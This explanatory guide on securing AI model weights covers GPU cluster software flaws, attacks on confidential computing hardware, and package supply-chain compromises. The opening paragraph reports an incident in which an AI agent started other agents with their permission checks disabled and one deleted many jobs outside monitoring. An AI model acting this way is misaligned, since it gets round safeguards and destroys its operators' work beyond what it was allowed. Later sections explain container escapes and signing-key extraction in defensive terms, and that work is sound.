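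Some of the users are now AI agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog ai.rud.is, recounts an incident on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task there. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. The company's monitoring didn't cover any of these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the checks. A cloud engineer will recognize the underlying mistake of giving an automated account too many permissions, but may not have seen an account create others on its own initiative.

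Outsiders can't easily judge how well these limits work. According to ai.rud.is, the August report has caveats on six of the ten controls, but Anthropic blacked out the caveats and didn't say which controls they apply to. The company also expects this work to get harder as it adds computing power from providers whose security is uneven.

Customers can use Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post, points out that ASL-3 promises protection from corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at these three cloud companies. Anthropic said in 2025 that such partners must have equivalent controls, including audit logs, code review by several people and protection against insiders. An engineer who has worked for one of these providers would be well placed to test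 that claim because they would know which of the provider's staff can access a customer's running machines.

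## Security flaws in the software that runs GPU clusters

A training cluster runs much of the same software as an ordinary cloud data centre. Cloud engineers usually try to keep customers and programs apart, but a training cluster has to make thousands of machines work as one computer. This difference affects every layer of the software and helps explain several flaws that researchers and attackers have found since 2023.

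### How a training job runs

To train a model, a researcher submits a job to a scheduler, a program that finds free accelerators and starts the training code on them. Slurm, a common scheduler, comes from scientific supercomputing, while Kubernetes comes from Google's experience running internet services. Ray, an open-source framework that Anyscale maintains, splits a Python program across many machines and often runs on Kubernetes.

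Most cloud engineers know Kubernetes well, but they typically use it to run many copies of a web service, any of which can stop without disturbing the others. A training job is a single program spread over many machines that exchange results after every step, so if one machine stops, the rest have to wait. A research cluster may also run new code that nobody else has reviewed, while a web company's cluster mostly runs reviewed programs.

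Slurm will be less familiar. Its users are usually colleagues with ordinary Linux accounts on shared machines. In a common setup, every machine holds the same secret key to authenticate requests, so an intruder with administrator rights on one machine can impersonate any cluster user. Cloud engineers are more used to giving each program its own short-lived credentials.

The scheduler often starts the code in a container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. Cloud engineers know the main weakness of containers, which is that they share the host machine's kernel (the core of the operating system), whereas a virtual machine has its own. On a GPU cluster, the container also needs access to the accelerators. To provide this for Nvidia's chips, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit has to open a controlled gap in the container's isolation whenever the container starts.

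Inside the container, the training code sends its calculations to the GPU driver, part of which runs in the kernel with full control of the machine. Ordinary programs reach the closest cloud counterparts, the drivers for disks and network cards, only through a fairly narrow set of standard operations. The GPU driver accepts a much wider range of commands, which gives an attacker more ways to attack it. Operators also can't replace it without stopping every program using the GPU.

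The separate software that monitors the accelerators' health and workload can also have flaws. Markovic (2026) reported in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* that hundreds of exposed GPU servers were vulnerable to such an attack.

Machines on a cloud network normally exchange data through their operating systems, where firewalls and monitoring tools can inspect it. This is too slow for large training jobs, so clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system. This traffic bypasses security software on the machine, so operators have to use the network cards and switches to separate users. The cards' drivers also need patching. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists fixes for two of Nvidia's network driver packages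 in July 2025.

A training job reads its data from shared storage and saves checkpoints there. This storage is often a shared file system, which can supply thousands of machines at once and lets them open remote checkpoints like local files. Many of these systems rely on each machine to report which user is making a request, so anyone who becomes administrator of one machine may be able to read other people's checkpoints. A cloud engineer might instead expect something like Amazon's S3, which checks the identity behind each request and can log it.

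### Two ways out of Nvidia's containers

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, noticed that AI service providers often run different customers' models in containers on the same machine. They wondered whether a shared GPU could leak one customer's data to another. While investigating, they found that the NVIDIA Container Toolkit was an easier target and set the GPU question aside.

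Wiz researchers reported their first flaw to Nvidia on 1 September 2024. Nvidia's Container Toolkit checked certain file locations inside a container before using them, and a malicious container could change them between the check and the use. The container could then read every file on the host machine and take control of it. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), an advisory from the security team for the EU's institutions, rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's standard severity scale. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected more than 35% of cloud environments.

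Nvidia released a patch on 26 September, in version 1.16.2, but it didn't fully fix the flaw. Wiz withheld the technical details until Nvidia released a second patch, version 1.17.4, in early 2025. Wiz had found several cloud providers where the attack worked. At some of them, an attacker could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. The flaw also affected gVisor, a Google tool that isolates containers more strictly, although the last step of the attack needed changes there.

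Wiz reported another escape at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2025. The toolkit connects a container to the GPU by running a helper program on the host with administrator rights. The helper accepted settings from the container it was preparing, so a malicious container could make it run the attacker's code. In *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025), the contest's organiser, Zero Day Initiative, attributed the flaw to a lack of restrictions on these settings.

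This flaw also scored 9.0. Nvidia warned in its advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that attackers could tamper with data or disclose it. Nvidia fixed the flaw in July with version 1.17.8 and offered operators who couldn't upgrade immediately a setting that turns off the vulnerable feature.

A cloud engineer can understand either flaw without knowing machine learning. The first comes from checking a file before using it without making sure that it stays the same, and the second from trusting settings supplied by an untrusted program. Programmers have been making both mistakes for decades. *NVIDIAScape*, Wiz's report on the second escape, argues that such "old-school" flaws are a more immediate danger to AI systems than futuristic attacks that use AI. Wiz sells cloud security, and its evidence here consists of demonstrations. A July 2025 CISA note in MITRE's public record of the second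 flaw listed no known exploitation.

Many teams patch internet-facing machines first, a habit that might mislead an engineer here. Wiz points out that internet exposure doesn't matter for this attack, because it arrives inside the container's own files, which an employee may have downloaded from a public source. An escape is also dangerous on a machine that no other customer uses, because the host may have access to shared storage full of checkpoints or hold keys to the rest of the cluster.

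Wiz advises against relying on containers alone and recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. But *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw that let a virtual machine read its host's memory in live systems at Vercel, a cloud company. Using the flaw to run code on the host worked only in lab tests.

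An engineer who protects weights therefore has to consider what each host can access as well as how hard it is to break into. If a machine runs only one team's jobs and can open only that team's files, an escape gives the attacker much less.

### Ray clusters that accepted anyone's jobs

Attackers have exploited Ray's weaknesses on a large scale. According to the *Security* page of its documentation, Ray runs whatever code it receives, doesn't distinguish an experiment from malware, and doesn't isolate jobs that share a cluster. Its maintainers expect operators to isolate the cluster on a network that only trusted people and programs can reach.

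In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, which fixed four of them in version 2.8.1 and disputed the fifth. That flaw let anyone who could reach Ray's dashboard over the network submit a job containing any code, without a password. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, scores it 9.8 out of 10 and records Anyscale's objection that Ray isn't intended for use outside a strictly controlled network.

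Many users had put Ray on the open internet anyway. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described attacks that had begun by September 2023. The intruders mostly used the stolen computing power to mine cryptocurrency. They also gained access to database passwords, cloud accounts and private login keys, and on some machines they could have stolen or altered AI models. Victims included universities, medical companies and cryptocurrency firms. Oligo didn't name a frontier developer among them, though it cited Anyscale as saying that OpenAI uses Ray.

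Oligo and Anyscale disagreed about who was responsible. Anyscale said Ray was meant to run the code submitted to it. It accepted that Ray should eventually have access checks, but said they were complicated to add and might break existing systems. Oligo replied that some ready-made installation files exposed the dashboard by default, and that AI specialists often didn't know about the risk. Many scanning tools ignore disputed flaws, so a security team could run its usual scan, find nothing and still have a cluster that accepted jobs from anyone.

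Anyscale was right that a cluster shouldn't be on the open internet, but later changes to the software support Oligo's view that a warning in the documentation wasn't enough. Soon after Oligo's report, Anyscale released a tool that checks for exposed clusters. In November 2025, Ray 2.52.0 added optional token authentication, which requires anyone who connects to present a shared secret. Ray's documentation describes turning this on by default, first for local clusters in version 2.59 and then for all clusters in version 2.61.

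These tokens are weaker than a cloud engineer would expect. They don't expire, all the cluster's users share the same one, and it is sent unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. A shared token can keep strangers out, but it can't be used to tell which researcher submitted a job or to stop one team from reading another's work.

In the same month, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, reported a new campaign that exploited the disputed flaw. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling to spread their software to every machine in a cluster. They often used only about 60% of the cluster's processors and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring. One cluster had more than a thousand active machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another server, shared storage gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. Cryptocurrency miners had little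 use for that archive, but a spy who got in the same way might have copied it instead of using the processors.

It is unclear how many organisations the attacks reached. Oligo wrote in 2024 that attackers had compromised thousands of servers, but *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), by the internet-scanning company Censys, found 315 affected hosts that month. The counts may differ because one visible host can lead to a cluster of many machines. Oligo's 2025 figure of more than 230,000 exposed servers includes some honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers), and many of the other servers may never have been attacked.

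A frontier AI developer is unlikely to put its main cluster on the open internet, so a later Ray flaw may be more relevant to it. If someone running Ray on a laptop visited a malicious web page, the page could send commands to Ray through the browser. *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw* (Paganini, 2026) gives this flaw a severity score of 9.4.

Anyscale fixed CVE-2025-62593 in Ray version 2.52.0, but attackers were still finding older versions nine months later. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to patch, according to Anyscale's account, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026). A firewall wouldn't have helped much, because the attack ran through the victim's browser, which was already inside the trusted network.

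### A flaw that a customer's video could reach

Inference servers are more exposed to outsiders than training clusters because they process whatever customers send. In February 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, vLLM's error message for an invalid image revealed where some of its data was stored in memory. That made it much easier to exploit a separate bug in the software that decodes images and video. Together, the two flaws could let an outsider run code on the server.

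Orca Security, another cloud security company, reported a score of 9.8 and said that only installations with video models needed to patch urgently. Nobody had publicly confirmed an attack at that point. The vLLM project fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1.

Frontier developers may use their own inference software, but they still have to decode customers' images and videos. Web companies have dealt with faulty media decoders for years, and one common defence is to decode files in a separate, restricted process. This is especially worthwhile on an inference server because its memory holds the decrypted weights.

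### What isolation and patching cost

Operators would reduce many of these risks by following standard cloud practice, which is to put each job in its own virtual machine, encrypt all traffic, check every request and patch within days. But on a training cluster, encryption and extra checks can slow each exchange between machines, and the other accelerators have to wait for the slowest one.

Neither Wiz nor Ray's maintainers say how large the slowdown is, which depends on the hardware and the job. Even a small slowdown can be expensive. Oligo found in 2024 that a GPU machine from Amazon could cost up to $858,480 a year, or $98 an hour. At that price, if a security measure made a 60-day run on a thousand machines take 5% longer, the extra three days would cost about $7 million. A large developer probably pays less per machine but uses many more of them.

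Stopping for a patch costs less than a permanent slowdown. Suppose engineers stop the same run two hours after its last checkpoint and need another hour to restart it. They lose three hours, worth about $294,000. If they stop just after a checkpoint, they lose only the hour for the restart, worth $98,000. On these figures, a team has much more reason to resist a permanent slowdown than an occasional stop. Long runs also stop by themselves when chips fail, and the security team can use those stops to install waiting patches.

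Some patches don't require stopping jobs. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs when a container starts, so an operator can often update it while a job is running. Installing a new GPU driver or kernel usually means stopping everything on the machine. Inference servers are easier to patch because operators can move customers' requests to other servers and update a few at a time, as they would with a website.

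A patch can also break a training job. Nvidia's second fix for the 2024 container flaw changed which of its libraries a container loads by default, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359*, so a job that relied on the old behaviour might fail or behave differently after the update. Testing the patch on a small job first is safest, but the team may not have time if attackers are already using the flaw.

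One compromise is to guard the cluster's boundary closely and let the machines inside exchange data at full speed. Ray's maintainers recommend separate clusters for work that needs isolation. Red Hat's platform for running AI workloads enforces network isolation, authentication and access control around Ray clusters so that researchers don't have to set them up themselves. Dividing a large cluster may leave one team's accelerators idle while another team waits. An intruder who gets past the boundary, perhaps through a researcher's laptop, may face few further controls inside.

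Many useful security checks happen only once per job or file, so they don't slow training. Before a job starts, the scheduler can confirm who submitted it and whether its container comes from an approved source. The storage system can check who is opening a checkpoint. Requiring a password in Ray wouldn't have slowed training either. Anyscale said it delayed adding one because it was hard to do without breaking existing systems.

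### What a cloud engineer should learn first

A cloud engineer can use their knowledge of containers, Kubernetes, patching and access control from the start. The first thing to learn is how one training job behaves across several machines. A good exercise is to run a small job on two or more rented GPU machines, stop one machine, and restart the job from a checkpoint. The engineer can then trace where the checkpoint went and list every account and machine that could have read it.

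This should come before the mathematics of neural networks, because the engineer will soon have to negotiate with researchers over patches and restrictions. Someone who can't tell a check that runs once per job from one that runs at every step may ask for protections that the researchers will rightly refuse, or drop others that would barely affect their work. RDMA and shared file systems are sensible next topics, since a cloud engineer's usual tools don't show much of what happens there.

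## Confidential computing on AI accelerators and the physical attacks on it

Ordinary encryption stops protecting model weights once a server decrypts them to run the model. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data during computation, even from the machine's operator. The processor reserves part of its memory as a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which the operating system can't read. It also provides attestation, a signed statement identifying the device and the software running on it.

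Confidential computing is useful to AI developers because they often run models on other companies' machines. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, separates three roles: a cloud provider runs the chip, a chip maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. A developer that rents the machine is the customer, and its model weights are part of the data. If the hardware works as intended, neither a corrupt cloud administrator nor an intruder who has taken over the host can copy the weights from memory. Hardware security specialists are best able to judge whether the hardware works as intended.

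### A protected inference, step by step

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design. Pattern Labs is now called Irregular. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how two generations of Nvidia's chips handle the GPU's part. Put together, the steps are:

1. **Preparing the model.** The developer encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. It keeps the decryption key on a key server, which releases keys only under set rules. It also records a fingerprint of the program that will run in the enclave, so that any change to the code will show.
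2. **Starting the machine.** The main processor (CPU) starts a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host can't read. The GPU has an identity key built into the chip and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
3. **Opening a channel.** The GPU's driver, inside the virtual machine, agrees on a shared encryption key with the GPU's firmware.
4. **Attestation.** The CPU signs a report that includes the program's fingerprint, and the GPU signs one about its own identity and firmware. No calculation can start on the GPU until it has passed this check.
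5. **Releasing the key.** The enclave sends its report to the key server, along with a new public key. If the report is valid, the server encrypts the key to the weights so that only this enclave can open it.
6. **Loading the weights.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU and places them in a shared area of memory. The GPU collects them and decrypts them in its own protected memory.
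7. **Answering requests.** Customers' requests and the model's answers cross between CPU and GPU in the same encrypted form. Debugging ports and performance counters stay off because they could leak data.

Some companies already sell this kind of protection. According to the *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, an AI developer, its Model Vault Encrypted service runs models in a confidential virtual machine. Customers can check the machine through Intel's attestation service before they send any data. Anthropic's paper proposes a design rather than describing how Claude runs. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for the same purpose, criticises Anthropic's paper for giving a high-level overview without a deployable implementation.

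Even a perfect enclave would leave some conventional weaknesses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over a developer's Amazon administrator account. The intruder could edit the key server's policy to grant themselves permission to decrypt, then read the weights without attacking the enclave. Running the key server inside the enclave would prevent this, and RAND's two highest security levels effectively require it. But this setup is difficult to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage.

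Old enclave programs are another weakness. If the developer replaces a flawed program but forgets to withdraw the old version's access to the key, an attacker can start the old version again. It will pass attestation because the developer once approved it.

### How TEE.fail extracted Intel's signing key

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company disclosed an attack on the memory of Intel and AMD server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes their interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and passes signals to a logic analyser, which records them. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The researchers built theirs for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, an outdated analyser, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

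The interposer captured only encrypted data, but *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel's encryption always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same ciphertext until the key changes. An attacker who can't decrypt a value can still recognise it when it reappears at that address. Nvidia avoids this problem on the link between CPU and GPU by changing one input to the encryption for every message. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers had a similar safeguard, but Intel dropped it on its server chips as the memory they could protect grew from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

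Chuang and colleagues used these repetitions to recover the key used to authenticate an Intel machine's attestation reports. Signing involves a long calculation with a secret number. To save time, the software first stores a table of partial results, then looks up one entry for each chunk of the number. With four-bit chunks, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit number takes 64 lookups. The researchers matched the ciphertext at each lookup to a table entry, which let them work out the number chunk by chunk while observing only one signing operation.

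The attack also required control of the machine's software, so the machine's operator could carry it out, but someone with only physical access could not. The interposer could monitor only one memory channel, while Intel's protection requires at least eight memory modules. The researchers therefore changed the operating system so that the relevant data went to the module they were monitoring, and made the processor fetch it from memory instead of its internal cache.

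### From a forged CPU report to an unprotected GPU

With the stolen key, the researchers could sign a report that described any software as running safely on a fully updated Intel machine. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own while their workload ran without any protection. They did this without breaking the GPU's own encryption. They demonstrated the attack on a programming notebook host and a front end for a language model, both built with Dstack, a software kit for confidential computing.

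The same forgery could defeat step 5 of the protected inference. An attacker could buy a genuine Intel server, extract its key at home, and send a developer's key server a false report with the right fingerprint. If the key server accepted any genuine Intel machine, it would release the key that decrypts the weights. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to reach the key server. Guards at the developer's data centre wouldn't prevent the physical attack, because it would happen elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues tested blockchain and AI-hosting software, not a frontier developer's system, so how well the attack would work against one is unknown.

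Intel and AMD both declined to treat the attack as a flaw they had to fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains that such physical attacks are out of scope, as it had said about two earlier ones, WireTap and Battering RAM, on servers with older memory. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). The researchers had also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors. Intel told them that a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor already in use, can't change the memory encryption.

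Nvidia's position is harder to reconcile with the attack. Its white paper lists preventing data leaks through interposers on memory and on the CPU–GPU link as a goal, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". An attack that uses tweezers and second-hand parts seems not to fit that exclusion. But Nvidia can't meet the goal alone, because its design relies on Intel or AMD to protect the CPU's memory.

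### Why the building matters

The chip makers place physical attacks out of scope, so their customers have to trust whoever can open the server. A developer that owns and guards its data centre may find this acceptable. But in a rented data centre, the landlord's technicians may routinely replace faulty memory modules, which would give a bribed technician a good opportunity to fit an interposer. A developer that adopted confidential computing to avoid trusting the landlord would still have to trust the landlord's guards, hiring and repair procedures.

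Attestation normally proves that a chip is genuine, not where it is or who looks after it. Sakurai proposes that each organisation sign a certificate for every processor it manages, using the chip's unique ID. The key server then accepts a report only if the chip is on the organisation's list. A key stolen from another machine doesn't help the attacker, because the manufacturer's certificate ties it to that machine's ID. In tests on Intel processors, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

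Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for registered cloud providers. Sakurai's design works with chips from several makers. None of these lists would reveal an interposer inside an approved data centre, and Sakurai leaves that risk to the organisation that runs the building. The organisation also has to add each replacement processor to the list and remove those it sells or scraps, so keeping asset records becomes part of protecting the weights.

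Restricting physical access to servers does not protect them from software attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, first sold in 2021, without touching the hardware. They ran their own code on the small security processor inside the chip, then exploited weak access controls to read the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key. An intruder who did this to a machine on the approved list might be able to forge reports that appear to come from that machine.

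Researchers have also found ways to attack GPU memory from software. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack in which researchers corrupted a GPU's records of where it stores data. They could then read and change anything in the GPU's memory and go on to take over the rest of the computer.

### The SL5 authors' objection to Blackwell

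In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for resisting attacks by the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) object to how Nvidia's Blackwell chips divide work between the CPU and GPU. They want the accelerator to control memory isolation and code verification, which on Blackwell depend on an enclave in the CPU. They add that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

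TEE.fail shows why the dependence on the CPU matters. In step 6, the weights pass through the CPU's memory on their way to the GPU, so a flaw in the CPU's protection can expose them even if the GPU's protection has no flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator can obtain the key. The CPU would then pass along encrypted data it couldn't read, and an interposer on its memory would capture nothing useful. A modern AI accelerator's main memory is usually in the same package as the chip, with no slot for an interposer, so tapping it would be much harder.

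The draft would give each accelerator its own key store, which the host couldn't open, and would require tamper protection wherever data exists unencrypted. Accelerators would also have to check that all code has an approved signature, down to the individual operations in a calculation. Even that might not be enough, because a compromised host could arrange approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. The draft suggests having the firmware enforce an approved sequence. It points to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that excludes the CPU from its trusted components, but lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

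### What the protection costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how encryption affects performance on AI hardware. They ran the same workloads with confidential computing on and off, on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

| Workload | Slowdown |
| --- | --- |
| Inference on one GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
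| Inference on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Inference with unsuitable settings or software | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Confidential computing doesn't slow the GPUs' calculations, so the delays come from communication. Each instruction from the CPU to the GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer because it has to cross an encrypted channel. Software that sends hundreds of small instructions for every token slows down badly, while software that bundles them into one avoids most of the delay. In one synthetic test, each step took 2.41 times as long as it did without protection, and bundling cut that to 1.04 times. Nvidia also found minimal slowdown in its inference tests on Blackwell.

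Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and the hardware has to encrypt that traffic. In the earlier example of a 60-day run on a thousand machines, a 10% slowdown would cost about $14 million. A developer might reasonably protect inference first, especially on rented machines, and put more effort into guarding the building where it trains its models.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, assumed the hardware was secure and didn't measure traffic between servers, which a frontier training run depends on. Protected mode also turns off the profiling tools that engineers use to find out why a program is slow. Nvidia provides a development mode that turns the performance counters back on, but developers shouldn't use it with real weights.

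### What hardware specialists already know

People who have secured phones, payment terminals or firmware will recognise most of the individual mechanisms.

| Earlier work | What carries over |
| --- | --- |
| Secure phones | Identity keys built into the chip, signed start-up software, and blocks on returning to old, flawed versions |
| Payment hardware | Devices that erase their keys when someone opens them, two-person control of master keys, and inspection of equipment on delivery |
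| Firmware | Finding flaws in the small processors that start and manage a machine, and checking that updates are authentic |
| Side-channel research | Recovering secrets from power use, timing or repeated ciphertext, and designing software that leaks less |

Practical hardware skills also carry over to AI security. For *Hello Again* (2026), researchers built a custom interposer to attack the chip that stores a laptop's firmware, aiming to guess Windows PINs. They had to handle fast signals and reverse-engineer each manufacturer's design. Someone with that experience could test whether a technician could fit a similar device to an AI server, and whether anyone would notice. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers have already demonstrated physical attacks on language model systems that run on ordinary chips.

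The number of connected chips will be less familiar, because a phone usually has one main processor to protect, while a large model runs across many accelerators that have to trust one another. Nvidia left the links between GPUs unencrypted in the multi-GPU mode of its Hopper generation to improve performance. Blackwell encrypts them for up to eight GPUs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that Vera Rubin NVL72, a newer system, extends confidential computing to a whole rack. A training cluster, however, has many racks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of links between accelerators out of their paper.

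Protecting a model also takes different engineering from protecting a key, because a model is so much larger. A payment device can keep its key in a small sealed chip because the key is only a few dozen or a few hundred bytes long. The two-terabyte model from the earlier example wouldn't fit in the memory of eight B200 GPUs, which hold about 1.5 terabytes in total. The developer would have to compress the model or split it across two servers, and splitting it would send data over the links that Asad and Grunseid didn't measure.

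AES-GCM, the cipher Nvidia uses for data moving between CPU and GPU, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one message, so a developer that used it for the stored file would have to split the file into at least 30 parts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that model weights are more likely than most other data to exceed the amount a cipher can safely encrypt with one key.

Hardware specialists are used to long schedules, but a developer that buys its accelerators from another company has limited control over those schedules. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to approach chip makers while a new accelerator is at the architecture stage, because its security features take years to develop. A specialist who joins a developer may therefore spend much of their time writing requirements for chips that don't exist yet and finding ways to protect the ones already installed.

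## Compromised packages, model files and training data

Confidential computing can prove that a server runs the program its owner approved, but not that the program is harmless. If the developer has built a malicious library into the program, the enclave will run that library too. A model depends on outside code, model files, datasets and the work of vendors, which together make up the ML supply chain. Application security engineers, who look for flaws in software, and enterprise security teams have dealt with compromised code for years, but fewer have handled model files, and very few have had to protect training data.

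### How a security scanner led attackers to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. It often holds its users' keys for those services, which makes it attractive to thieves. Most users install it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

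LiteLLM believes that the attackers got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the latest version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that the scanner shared an environment with the steps that publish new releases. Any program in that environment could read the long-lived publishing credentials stored there. The attackers used them to upload packages directly to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's public source code.

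The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and login keys, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware could run even when nobody was using LiteLLM. The malware was discovered because of a bug that, according to the security company Trend Micro, made it keep starting new processes until the machine crashed. An advisory on the Openwall mailing list (2026) credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch with reporting the malware.

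LiteLLM says the malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. The longer figure is more plausible because PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. At the usual rate of about 1,700 a minute, all versions of LiteLLM together would have had only about 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes.

One victim was Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It is unclear how the group got the data, and nobody has confirmed reports that it included customers' datasets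 and details of their secret projects. Those datasets and details would interest a customer's rivals, because the data a developer buys can reveal part of how it trains its models.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and The Next Web (2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. Even so, by July Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion (Dina, 2026).

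Similar attacks have reached AI developers directly. In May 2026, a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, JavaScript's equivalent of PyPI, and of two on PyPI. According to a LiteLLM security update, one of the two was the official package of the French developer Mistral AI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how the campaign infected two employees' devices through TanStack, a common open-source library.

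The malware stole a small number of credentials from code repositories that the two employees could access. Those repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the company replaced them and told Mac users to update. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data or its intellectual property. OpenAI had already begun to roll out a setting that blocks newly published packages, but neither employee's device had it yet.

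### Pinning, waiting and changing the keys

The defences against these attacks are the same at an AI developer as at an insurance company. One is dependency pinning, or recording the exact version of every outside package so that a build never installs a new release automatically. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and installed the newest version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made container, was unaffected because its dependencies were pinned.

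Pinning a package to a version number alone gives weak protection, because the index could supply a different file under the same number. A lock file therefore also records a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package. Until July 2026, someone with stolen credentials could add new files to a years-old release on PyPI, the Python package index. PyPI now refuses new files for releases older than 14 days, according to an announcement that the software developer Willison quotes.

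Another defence is a cooldown, a setting that refuses packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM versions, because PyPI removed them within hours. A cooldown can also delay urgent patches. CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix the Ray flaw, and a strict cooldown could have used up all that time. PyPI notes that some popular update tools make an exception for security fixes.

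Cooldowns also depend on somebody examining the package during the wait. In March, a user gave the warning after their machine crashed. If every user had waited three days, discovery would have depended on the researchers who scan new uploads.

After an infection, the security team has to rotate every secret the malware could have read, which means replacing it and cancelling the old one. LiteLLM gave its users this advice in March, but failed to follow it when an employee accidentally published a master key in a public repository on 27 May. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that colleagues quickly removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

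On 10 October, an attacker used an unrevoked key to enter an internal tool for running AI agents. The tool held an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, where the company keeps its code. Eleven days later, the attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon accounts to see which AI models those accounts could use.

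LiteLLM had improved its release process since March. Dholakia lists isolated security scans, short-lived publishing credentials and signed Docker images in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. None of these stopped the October attack, because the attacker pointed the release system at a malicious repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. LiteLLM's own release system then built, signed and published the malware. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the signature and the record of origin looked correct as a result.

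Someone from a bank would recognise another weakness in this process. A two-person rule offers little protection if one attacker can act as both people or if an administrator can switch it off alone. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office. That week it had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang add that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

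### Why opening a model file can run code

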